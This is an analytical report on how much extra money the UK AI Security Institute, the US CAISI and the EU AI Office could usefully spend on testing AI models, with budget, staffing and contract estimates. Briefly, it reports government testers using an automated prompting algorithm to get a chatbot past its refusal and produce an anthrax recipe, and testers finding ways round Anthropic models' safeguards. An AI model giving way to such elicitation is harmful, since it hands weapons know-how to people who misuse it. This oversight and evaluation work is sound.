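# How much money government AI evaluation work can usefully absorb

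## What government AI evaluators do and what limits their work

Government AI evaluators test advanced AI models, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm and how well its safeguards hold. These structured tests examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The companies that build the models also run such tests. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave two reasons for governments to test models too: nobody outside a company could verify the results of its internal tests, and national security tests require sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

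Public bodies that evaluate AI, or have the power to, include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Pressure on governments to act grew during 2026, after models from the leading US developers OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. British ministers promised AISI more money in October, and some members of Congress want a larger budget for CAISI. How much extra money these bodies could use well depends first on their purpose.

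### The three bodies

AISI grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its jobs were to test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. DSIT decided at the start that the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described its remit as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and wrote that the team had always had these priorities. That slightly overstates the continuity, since the founding paper had also listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things to test early.

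In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department, and divided its functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, put AISI under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, instead named the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two are compatible because the new office houses the core of the Cabinet Office, and in November 2026 AISI's official page described it as "part of the Cabinet Office". The move gave AISI no statutory powers. As The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI still gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers.

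CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it new tasks. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said CAISI would be industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, assess foreign systems, and help industry write voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists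 almost the same tasks as before, and most of the centre's agreements and test reports still carry the name CAISI.

No statute defines CAISI's role, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings, as Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026. Its reporting line is also less settled than the organisation chart suggests. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), cited two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent leader at the time. Its standards work still continues in public. On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much better people do a task with AI help than without it.

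Unlike the other two bodies, the AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it on 24 January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act came into force. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), it is the only authority that supervises the providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT), and it can request evaluations of those models and impose fines. It also writes guidance, works with European standards bodies, represents the Commission in international forums and helps coordinate a network of "AI Factories". Its budget could therefore grow a good deal without funding any more model tests.

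### One round of testing

A round of testing is all the work that one body does on one model, and it starts with access. Under the agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI evaluate models before public release, and developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns about its safeguards but not about its knowledge. Access costs the public body little money, but it depends on the developer's consent, and sometimes on another government's.

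To build the tests, staff decide which danger to look for, write the tasks, and agree with specialists on what counts as a dangerous answer. Testing hacking skills may require a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack safely, and some national security tests require a classified setting. Part of this work can be reused for later models. AISI has also published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other testers can use and build on.

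Running the tests takes computing power. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, described four AISI experts in May 2026 trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused. The experts then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Each attempt uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model. People also had to design the algorithm, so even the most automated stage of the round needs scarce staff.

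Reading the results takes time, particularly with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a paper on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the booking existed at the end. An agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, which the tester will find only by going through the whole run.

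The round ends with a report, often to several readers. AISI sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and writes back. CAISI gets feedback from evaluators across government through the TRAINS Taskforce. Publication is a separate choice. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, while AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Six days is very little time for careful work, so a tester needs people and tools in place before the model arrives.

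### Requested, allocated, spent

Arguments about funding for these bodies use three kinds of figure. A request is the amount someone asks for. An allocation is the amount a government or legislature assigns to the body for a stated period. The outturn is the amount the body actually spent, which is known only after the period ends.

Funding figures for CAISI vary widely because some describe proposed authorisations and others describe money the centre had. In the US system, authorising a sum permits Congress to provide it later but does not itself provide any money. In mid-2026 a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100m for the centre. Another bill would have authorised only $20m, because a House rule barred it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The centre had about $15m for the year, made up of $10m appropriated by Congress and a loan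 from a federal technology fund.

On 24 October 2026, days before the Budget, the British government announced an additional £120m for AISI, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would be £60m a year over two years, or £30m a year over four. The money becomes an allocation when it is assigned to particular years of a particular department's budget, and outturn when it is spent on salaries, contracts and computing, which takes time. Comparing an announced total, such as the £360m that The New York Times gave for AISI, with other figures requires knowing how many years it covers.

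DSIT (2026) published its accounts for the year to 31 March 2026 on 14 July, three and a half months after the year ended. On the same timetable, the first accounts that could show spending of any of the new money would appear in the summer of 2027, probably from another department. Reorganisation can also slow the spending itself. When the Lords debated the end of DSIT, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a change of this sort takes 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). That was a prediction, and AISI may well have avoided the worst of the delay by moving as a unit.

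### The binding constraint

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a testing body has staff for ten rounds a year, access to six models and computing power for twenty rounds. It will complete six:

rounds = min(staff, access, computing power) = min(10, 6, 20) = 6

Suppose an evaluation body has enough staff for 10 rounds of evaluation a year, enough access to models for 6, and enough computing power for 20. It can complete only 6 rounds, because access is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets how much work gets done. Doubling the computing power or hiring 50% more staff would still leave it at 6. If four more developers each provided a model the next year, the body could complete 10 rounds, and staff would become the limit. If a finance ministry had paid for more chips, they would have added no rounds in either year, though the accounts would show the money as fully spent.

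Real evaluation bodies are more complicated than this. Rounds differ in depth, and spare computing power could allow more attempts at each test on the same six models, which may be worth having even though the count stays at six. Staff who can complete ten rounds a year can do less than one a month, so if three developers release models in the same fortnight, staff are the limit in that fortnight, even if they are not the limit over the year as a whole. The inputs can also partly replace one another, for example when an algorithm sends prompts that a person would otherwise have typed.

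Even so, the example is a good guide to absorptive capacity, meaning how much extra money a body can turn into useful work in a given period. With more money, a body can buy computing power fairly quickly and hire skilled staff more slowly. Money may not secure access to models at all, since a developer that has agreed to share a model voluntarily can also decline. Where access is the limit, a body could have almost no use for extra money for further rounds of evaluation, even if its current budget looks small.

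### Three questions about extra money

People who argue about these budgets often treat three questions as one: whether the body can spend the money, whether the spending produces more testing, and whether the testing changes any decision. The invented body with its extra chips can spend the money but does no more testing as a result, and nobody could tell that from its accounts alone.

Even the amount of testing is hard to measure. DSIT said AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by mid-2026, while NIST said in May that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations. These totals don't show that CAISI does more testing, because one model can go through several evaluations and CAISI's total includes assessments of models already on the market.

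Evidence on the third question is mixed. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model itself only days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which was made by a handful of people close to the president. In Britain, a peer complained on 16 June that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of both models before launch and that Anthropic had released the model regardless, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of the Lords exchange. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay launches. The minister confirmed that the tests took place before launch.

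The complaint leaves open whether Anthropic repaired those weaknesses first, but some evidence suggests that developers often repair what AISI finds. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that simulates attacks, told The New York Times that companies strengthen their systems with its help, and developers' published documents on recent models credit AISI with finding several of the vulnerabilities listed. AISI's testing therefore seems to change safeguards more readily than release dates. If a legislator's main worry is that nobody can stop a launch, the remedy is a statute, because a larger testing budget would not address that worry.

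Anyone judging a proposed increase can answer four questions in order. The first is what budget and staff each of the three bodies has, with the date, period and kind of each figure. The second is how much of each budget goes to testing rather than standards, grants or policy, and what one round of testing costs. The third is whether staff, access or computing power limits the testing. The fourth is at what point another round would teach too little to justify its cost. It makes sense to estimate how much money each body could use only after answering these questions.

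## Comparing the three bodies' budgets and staff

AISI's published budget is far larger than CAISI's. The AI Office has a published staff count but no separate budget. The table shows the period each figure covers and what kind of figure it is. The British financial year runs from April to March and the US fiscal year from October to September, so US "fiscal 2026" means October 2025 to September 2026.

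| Body | Period | Money | Kind of figure | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66m | Allocation | |
| AISI (UK) | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60m a year, £240m in all | Planned allocation (October 2025) | Roughly 100 employees (May 2026); over 100 technical staff (July 2026) |
| AISI (UK) | No years given | £120m extra | Budget announcement (October 2026) | |
| CAISI (US) | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Ceiling from Congress (January 2026) | No count in NIST's budget slides |
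| CAISI (US) | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $10m, about $5m a year | Loan from a federal technology fund | |
| CAISI (US) | Fiscal 2027 | $28m | Request | |
| AI Office (EU) | Spring 2026 | No separate budget line | | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |

None of these sums is an outturn. They are plans, ceilings, requests and promises, and the three governments attach different conditions to them.

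### United Kingdom

DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66m for 2025/26 on 4 April. Its longer plan, published on 30 October (DSIT, 2025), gave AISI £60m in each of the next four years. In a footnote, DSIT described this as funding "to maintain current operations".

AISI's £60m a year was the only line in the plan that stayed the same in all four years. Over the same period, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was due to go from £220m to £400m. If inflation ran at 2%, AISI's £60m in 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5m in 2026/27 prices. The £60m was also 9% below the £66m for 2025/26, and DSIT did not explain how a smaller sum would maintain the same operations. The 2025/26 figure may have included one-off purchases. If it didn't, AISI was facing a small cut before the Budget, and keeping it at £66m a year for four years would use £24m of the new £120m.

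DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, because it planned to move some money between years and shift funds away from programmes that underspent. AISI's actual spending is hard to check because AISI was a directorate inside DSIT and its spending is included under broader headings. The spending overview in the accounts that DSIT published in July 2026 breaks down £15.5bn but has no line for AISI. The table of capital budgets in DSIT's memorandum on its revised 2025/26 spending plans has no line for AISI either, although it has a £2.9m line for the Information Commissioner's Office.

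The extra £120m came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) attaches no years to it, though the same release spreads £23m for the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years". The trade press and the industry body techUK repeated the AISI sum without a period, in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The annual total therefore depends on an assumption:

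| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | AISI's total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120m | £180m, then back to £60m |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60m | £120m, then back to £60m |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m |

Three years is the most natural guess, because the existing plan ends in March 2030, more than half of 2026/27 had passed by the time of the Budget, and the AI Economics Institute's money runs for three years. It is still a guess, so it would be worth anyone with access to the Treasury asking for the yearly breakdown before using an annual figure. All four readings give AISI £360m over the four years to March 2030, but the yearly spending differs greatly. £90m a year is 50% more than the old plan, while £180m in one year would mean tripling the institute's spending within months and then cutting it back.

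The same Budget includes several other sums that could be mistaken for AISI funding. It provides £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £60m for a National Cyber Shield and £70m for a centre that looks for cyber vulnerabilities. Together with AISI's £120m, these make up the £415m that techUK counts as AI security. Professional Security also lists £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200m in model credits to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, but these can't be used to pay salaries.

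The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees, but DSIT's accounts two months later put AISI's technical staff alone at over 100. The institute may have grown in between, or the newspaper may have rounded or counted only technical staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that wants a larger CAISI, plans for one support employee to every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it describes as in line with bodies such as AISI. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 110 to 117. This is probably a low estimate, since DSIT said "over" 100 and the ratio may leave out some policy staff.

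### United States

Congress settled CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding more than three months into the year, when the House passed the spending bill on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the bill, in which the appropriators directed "no less than" $55m to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10m of AI money to CAISI. This wording allows NIST to give CAISI less than $10m.

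Advocates soon dropped the "up to". On 21 April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than twenty other organisations wrote to House appropriators that Congress had appropriated $55m for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. IFP signed the letter, although a footnote in its own analysis correctly gives the amount as "up to $10M". A reader of the letter would think CAISI was sure to get $10m. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST's budget and policy directors dated 27 March, the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's spending plan for a fiscal year that was almost half over.

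The same letter cites NIST's total of $1.85bn. That total rose by about $690m that year, from $1,157m to $1,847m, but $663m of the increase was for outside projects and building works that members of Congress had chosen. The money for NIST's own laboratory programmes, which CAISI competes for, fell by about $13m.

The rest of CAISI's roughly $15m for fiscal 2026 is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The fund lent it $10m across fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half of that in each year. The loan predates CAISI's present name and remit and had a narrower purpose: building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. IFP includes it because this work overlaps with what the Trump administration now asks of the centre. That seems reasonable for comparing testing capacity, but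 the loan will end, and unless something replaces it, CAISI will start fiscal 2027 with about $5m a year less.

That leaves three "current budgets" in circulation:

- $10m is the ceiling in the fiscal 2026 appropriation.
- $11m is the base from which NIST built its request for fiscal 2027.
- $15m is the appropriation plus half of the loan.

NIST's slides do not explain why the base is $1m above the ceiling. Budget offices often adjust a base for pay rises and other fixed costs, which may account for the difference.

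Sources give two figures for the fiscal 2027 request. In their update of 16 June 2026, Gates and Szakal put it at $28.0m, an increase of $17.0m on the $11.0m base. IFP gives $27m, an increase of $16m on the same base. Nobody has published a reconciliation, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The $28m is the better figure to quote because it comes from the agency that would spend the money, and its parts add up.

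The two versions also describe the purpose differently. In NIST's slides, CAISI leads US testing of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyzes advanced Chinese models and the state of AI progress. The slides also link the expansion to global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. So the $17m increase is not only for testing, and a legislator who supports it for the testing alone should ask how NIST would divide it.

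CAISI's increase was part of a plan to shrink NIST. The request would have cut the laboratory programmes from $843.9m to $729.2m, or 14%, so other parts of the agency would have lost more than CAISI gained. By mid-June the House had produced its own version, which gave the laboratories slightly less, $725.4m. Gates and Szakal gave House figures only for NIST's main accounts, with no separate sum for CAISI. The House and Senate still had to finish their versions and reconcile them.

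A budget request is a poor guide to what Congress will provide. For fiscal 2026, the previous year, the president requested $707.2m for NIST's research and development, and Congress provided $843.9m, 19% more. Congress can also give one small centre less than requested, by a similar percentage.

In principle, NIST could also add to CAISI's budget without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70% of the research account, which it puts at roughly $1.1bn. But according to Federal Budget IQ, agencies may reallocate resources only as the bill allows, and they must follow set procedures to move money between programmes. A transfer to CAISI might be possible, but NIST would have to negotiate it with the appropriations committees, so the money is not assured.

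CAISI's headcount is harder to establish than its money. NIST's budget slides do not include it. A rough ceiling comes from IFP's cost model, which puts a technical employee at about $350,000 a year all-in (salary plus pension, office, equipment and overheads). The model adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power. Each employee therefore goes with a total budget of:

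$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

On that basis, $10m would support about 22 people, $15m about 33 and $28m about 62. The actual number could be lower if posts are empty. It could also be higher, because other federal agencies, such as the Department of Energy, can lend staff to CAISI while continuing to pay them. IFP mentions such loans as a stopgap.

### European Union

The best staff count for the AI Office comes from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. In spring 2026, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, Polish member of the European Parliament Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff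 members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

A majority of 40 means the unit had at least 21 technical staff when AISI had about 100. Other parts of the Office may have technical staff, but Virkkunen's reply does not break them down. Her count predates August 2026, when the Office gained its full enforcement powers and could compel providers to give it information and, where necessary, access to their models. The number may have risen since.

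The AI Office has no budget line like AISI's because it is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency. The Commission pays the Office's staff, like the rest of its workforce, from the EU's administrative budget. Large programmes such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe cover most other costs, but they also fund supercomputers, research grants and much else unrelated to testing models. Anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from parliamentary replies for the headcount, the programmes' annual plans for AI projects, and tender notices for testing contracts.

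Even estimating the payroll requires assuming a cost per employee. At an all-in cost of €100,000 to €200,000 a year, a range chosen only for illustration, 140 staff cost €14m to €28m and 40 staff cost €4m to €8m. Adding programme money could make either total several times larger, depending on what is counted. For example, a plan the Office helps coordinate might include an AI Factory, which gives companies and researchers computing power for developing AI but adds nothing to the Office's ability to test a dangerous model.

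The EU also gets some technical help from outside the AI Office. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. A table that lists only the AI Office omits this help, just as the CAISI rows omit work done by other US departments.

### How comparisons go wrong

The New York Times compared AISI's £360m, about $480m, with the roughly $10m that CAISI would receive "this year". Each number may be fair on its own, but readers could conclude from the comparison that Britain spends 48 times as much as the United States, when only the $10m is for a single year.

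US fiscal 2026 overlaps the second half of Britain's 2025/26 and the first half of 2026/27. If AISI spent evenly through both years, its budget for those twelve months was £33m plus £30m, or £63m. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) converted £120m to $161m, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI had roughly $84m. CAISI had about $15m with the loan, so Britain was spending between five and six times as much, far less than 48 times. Without the loan, the ratio would be more than eight.

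The different years the budgets cover are a bigger problem for the comparison than the exchange rate. The New York Times used a rate of about 1.33, and using 1.34 instead would barely change the figures. Most of the money goes to staff, and specialists' pay differs between London and Washington, so local pay matters more than the exchange rate in comparing how many people each body can hire.

The newspaper's £360m can't include the new £120m from the Budget, because the article appeared in May and the Budget was in October. AISI's planned £240m plus that £120m comes to exactly £360m, but the match is a coincidence. The newspaper's figure must cover a different set of years or payments.

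Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, describes AISI as having received £240m in 2025 along with an annual budget of about £66m, and compares this with $10m a year for the US. The government announced the £240m in 2025, but it covers the four years from April 2026. The £66m was for the year before that, and by September 2026 AISI's annual budget was £60m. A reader of the column could easily conclude that AISI had over £300m to spend in one year.

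Governments make this worse by announcing the same money repeatedly. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240m as part of £2bn for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was itself part of DSIT's settlement. DSIT listed the £240m again in October 2025, broken down by year, and once more in its accounts of July 2026. Adding up the three mentions would give £720m. The 2026 Budget calls the £120m "additional", which is good evidence that it is new, but it is still worth checking each announcement against the years that earlier ones covered. Similar mistakes with the US figures are to count the whole $10m loan in fiscal 2026, which gives CAISI $20m, or to credit the centre with all $55m of NIST's AI money.

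Headcounts are similarly misleading. The AI Office has more than 140 staff in total, against roughly 100 at AISI, but much of the Office's work is not testing. A closer comparison is between the 40 or so people in its safety unit and AISI's 100-odd technical staff. Even these figures overstate both bodies' testing capacity, because a safety unit in a regulator also has to read companies' documents and prepare enforcement cases, and AISI's technical staff do research as well as testing. AISI also advises policymakers and has put more than £15m into grants for outside researchers, so its budget covers more than testing.

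Another common approach is to scale a budget to the size of the country. IFP calculates that if the US spent the same share of its government budget on its evaluation centre as the UK does, it would spend $850m a year. This comparison may help shame a legislature into spending more, but it is a weak guide to need, because testing a model takes much the same work whichever government pays for it. A larger country might reasonably want to test more, for instance because it has more agencies that use AI or more military systems to protect, but that argument would depend on specific tasks, not on the share of government spending.

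### Money per head

AISI is the only one of the three bodies with both a published annual budget and headcount. Its budget of £60m for 2026/27, divided among 100 to 117 staff, comes to between £510,000 and £600,000 per person, or about $690,000 to $805,000. The staff counts date from the first four months of that financial year, so they are reasonably comparable with the budget.

CAISI's equivalent is $454,000 per head, which is an assumption in IFP's model. The headcount of 33 came from dividing CAISI's $15m by that figure, so dividing $15m by 33 only returns the assumption. The problem is more obvious for the AI Office, whose money per head is whatever one assumes an official costs. A reliable comparison needs a payroll count from NIST and at least a payroll total from the Commission.

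If the US estimate is roughly right, AISI has one and a half to nearly two times as much money per employee as CAISI. IFP sets aside only 8% for computing power and 10% for contracts and grants, and AISI probably spends a larger share on both. A body that gives grants to universities will have more money per employee than one that does the same research itself, even if both fund the same amount of work. So the difference doesn't mean that Britain pays its testers better or wastes money.

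High funding per head could also be a sign that AISI is short of staff. The £60m is an allocation, so if AISI has trouble filling posts, the calculation still includes the money for those posts but not the missing staff. The Budget will have a similar effect for a time. If the new money turns out to be £40m a year and arrives before any new employees do, AISI's budget per head will jump to between £850,000 and £1m without any increase in testing.

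## Finding out how much of each budget goes on testing

None of the three bodies appears to publish a budget line for testing. In DSIT's accounts for 2025/26, AISI's £66m allocation is probably inside "Other Science and Research" (£440.7m) or "Other" (£600m). NIST's budget slides give one figure for everything CAISI does, and the AI Office has no separate budget. An estimate therefore has to start from staff counts, contract notices, grant announcements and what the bodies say they have tested.

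The estimate also needs a rule for what counts as testing. Here it covers building tests, running them on models, reading the results and reporting them. It leaves out research on making models safer, advice to ministers, and grants that don't pay for tests. Some cases will still be unclear, because a researcher may find a way round a model's safeguards and then work on a repair in the same week. AISI does not publish how its staff divide their time.

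### United Kingdom

AISI's grants are the easiest part of its budget to remove. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers up to £1m each to work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Announcing the Alignment Project* put the fund at over £15m in July 2025. It had grown to £27m by 20 February 2026, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, so AISI's own share is at most about £21m and probably a good deal less.

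It is unclear how much of the £27m is left. In February the government presented £27m as the size of the whole fund, announced the first 60 grants and promised a second round. But according to the Alignment Project's website, over £27m was awarded in the first round. If the website is right, the second round needs new money, some of which could come from AISI's £60m a year or the £120m in the October Budget.

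The other two grant programmes are smaller. The £5m Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping AI under human control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Some of the money may go on testing, because DSIT (2025) described the fund's purpose as developing "tools, evaluations, and mitigations". The Systemic AI Safety Grants went to 20 projects on risks to services such as financial markets and healthcare, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. At up to £200,000 each, the grants total no more than £4m.

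Contract notices are better evidence of testing, because they often describe what AISI is buying. In October 2024, DSIT (2025) hired the firm Smarter Society to run a fund that would buy evaluations from outside AISI and "massively increase" the number it had. The contract was advertised at up to £5.3m but was worth £2.3m, and it ended in March 2025. Under a contract that began the same month, AISI (2025) bought the design of a cyber range that works with Inspect, its evaluation software. The supplier also had to provide tasks, a solution to each one, automated grading, and an estimate of the expertise a person would need to complete them.

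Two larger contracts matter more for current spending:

- In July 2025, DSIT chose Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, from 18 bidders to help AISI study the hacking skills of AI models and their ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) gives an initial value of £2.5m and a total of £5m.
- AISI has a £5m contract for recruiting and paying people to take part in its studies. It expected about 20 uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people, with an average of 200 participants for about four hours. It also planned 20 to 40 "human impacts studies", most with around 1,000 participants doing tasks that take 10 to 90 minutes.

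The participant contract shows that even a well-described purchase can be hard to classify. Uplift studies clearly test what a model can help people do, but some of the human impacts studies may be general research on how AI affects its users. Uplift studies could account for between about a fifth and four fifths of participants' hours, depending on how many studies of each kind AISI runs and how long their tasks take.

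Other contracts are clearly not for model testing. DSIT paid RAND Europe £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring risks from AI in critical infrastructure. It also paid £720,000 for an organisation to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat AISI hosts. AISI spent about £64,000 on a review of its own risk assessment methods. In June 2026, DSIT (2026) awarded a short contract for security and programme support inside AISI. Both testing and the rest of AISI's work need some of that support.

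The table gives a low and a high estimate for 2026/27. Both start from AISI's £60m allocation and assume 110 employees, 100 of them technical. The pay figures and percentages are assumptions chosen to give a wide but believable range.

| AISI, 2026/27 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All-in cost per employee | £150,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of 110 employees | £16.5m | £22m |
| Grants paid during the year | £13m | £5m |
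| Left for computing, contracts and other costs | £30.5m | £33m |
| Technical staff time spent on testing | 30%, or £4.5m | 70%, or £14m |
| Share of the money left that goes on testing | 20%, or £6.1m | 70%, or £23.1m |
| **Total testing** | **£10.6m (18%)** | **£37.1m (62%)** |

The £13m figure for grants is based on AISI paying for the whole Challenge Fund and everything in the Alignment Project that OpenAI does not pay for, over two years. The £5m figure is based on AISI paying £10m towards the Alignment Project and spreading both programmes over three years.

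The result depends most on how much of the money left after pay and grants goes on testing. In the low estimate, raising that share from 20% to 70% would add about £15m, while raising testing's share of staff time from 30% to 70% would add £6m. The most useful question to ask AISI is therefore how much it spends each year on computing and outside contracts for evaluations.

The contracts give a rough check on the low estimate. If AISI spent the full £10m of its two larger contracts over two years, or £5m a year, £1.1m of the £6.1m would be left for computing and everything else. The low estimate could then hold only if AISI got much of its computing power free or from another public budget. The true figure is probably higher, but nothing published shows by how much.

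The number of models tested gives a check on the staff assumption. DSIT's count of more than 30 appears to start when AISI opened in November 2023, which works out to about 12 models a year up to March 2026. If 30 full-time staff did this work, each model would take about two and a half person-years, and with 70 staff it would take nearly six. Both are possible if the time includes building reusable tests, though six person-years would be a lot for a model that AISI tested in only one or two areas.

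### United States

CAISI has to divide its staff's time among testing, standards work, dealing with industry and tracking AI progress in China. Its draft guidance on uplift studies will help others test models, but writing it takes staff time that could go on testing. Assessing Chinese models counts as testing only when CAISI runs the models, rather than just reading about them.

The published evaluations cover only a small part of CAISI's work. They include joint tests with AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which came out in late 2024 under the centre's earlier name, and a September 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 NIST put the total at more than 40, so most evaluations have not been published. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the published list is now an even worse guide to how much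 testing it does.

NIST receives at least $55m for AI, of which CAISI receives at most $10m, so at least $45m goes to NIST's other AI research and measurement work. This work includes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and research on how to measure whether AI systems are accurate and secure. Some of this research may improve CAISI's tests, but very little of it is likely to involve testing new models for dangerous abilities.

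Public evidence about CAISI's contracts is also scarce. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, described a contract with the European Commission as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, but did not give the value of the earlier award. Since CAISI's total budget is about $15m a year, even a $1m or $2m contract would noticeably affect its testing budget.

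IFP's cost model is the best available guide to how CAISI spends its money. It implies that about $12.7m of the $15m for fiscal 2026 goes on staff and overheads, and $2.3m on contracts, grants and computing. If staff spend 30% of their time on testing and half of the $2.3m supports it, CAISI spends about $5m on testing, or a third of its budget. If staff spend 70% of their time on testing and all of the $2.3m supports it, CAISI spends about $11m, or three quarters of its budget. Both figures would be lower if NIST gave CAISI less than the $10m maximum.

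The estimate depends much more on staff time than on computing or contracts. Raising the assumed share of staff time spent on testing from 30% to 70% adds about $5m, while counting all of the $2.3m for computing and contracts instead of half adds just over $1m. NIST could narrow the estimate most by publishing how many staff CAISI has and how many of them mainly test models.

### European Union

The AI Office's testing is easier to trace, because a large part of it is in one tender with a published price. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put it at €9,080,000. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the notice for the tender, divides the work into six lots:

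1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. hacking and other cyber attacks
3. loss of control over AI systems
4. harmful manipulation of people
5. sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how AI interacts with society
6. software and cloud support for testing agents

The contractors for the first five lots have broadly the same tasks, though the amount varies by lot. They develop new tests that only the Commission will have, and bring existing public tests into its system. When the AI Office asks, they also carry out complex evaluations, including uplift studies and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Their other work is less directly related to testing. They run workshops to identify how a risk could lead to harm, write a standard procedure for assessing it, and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

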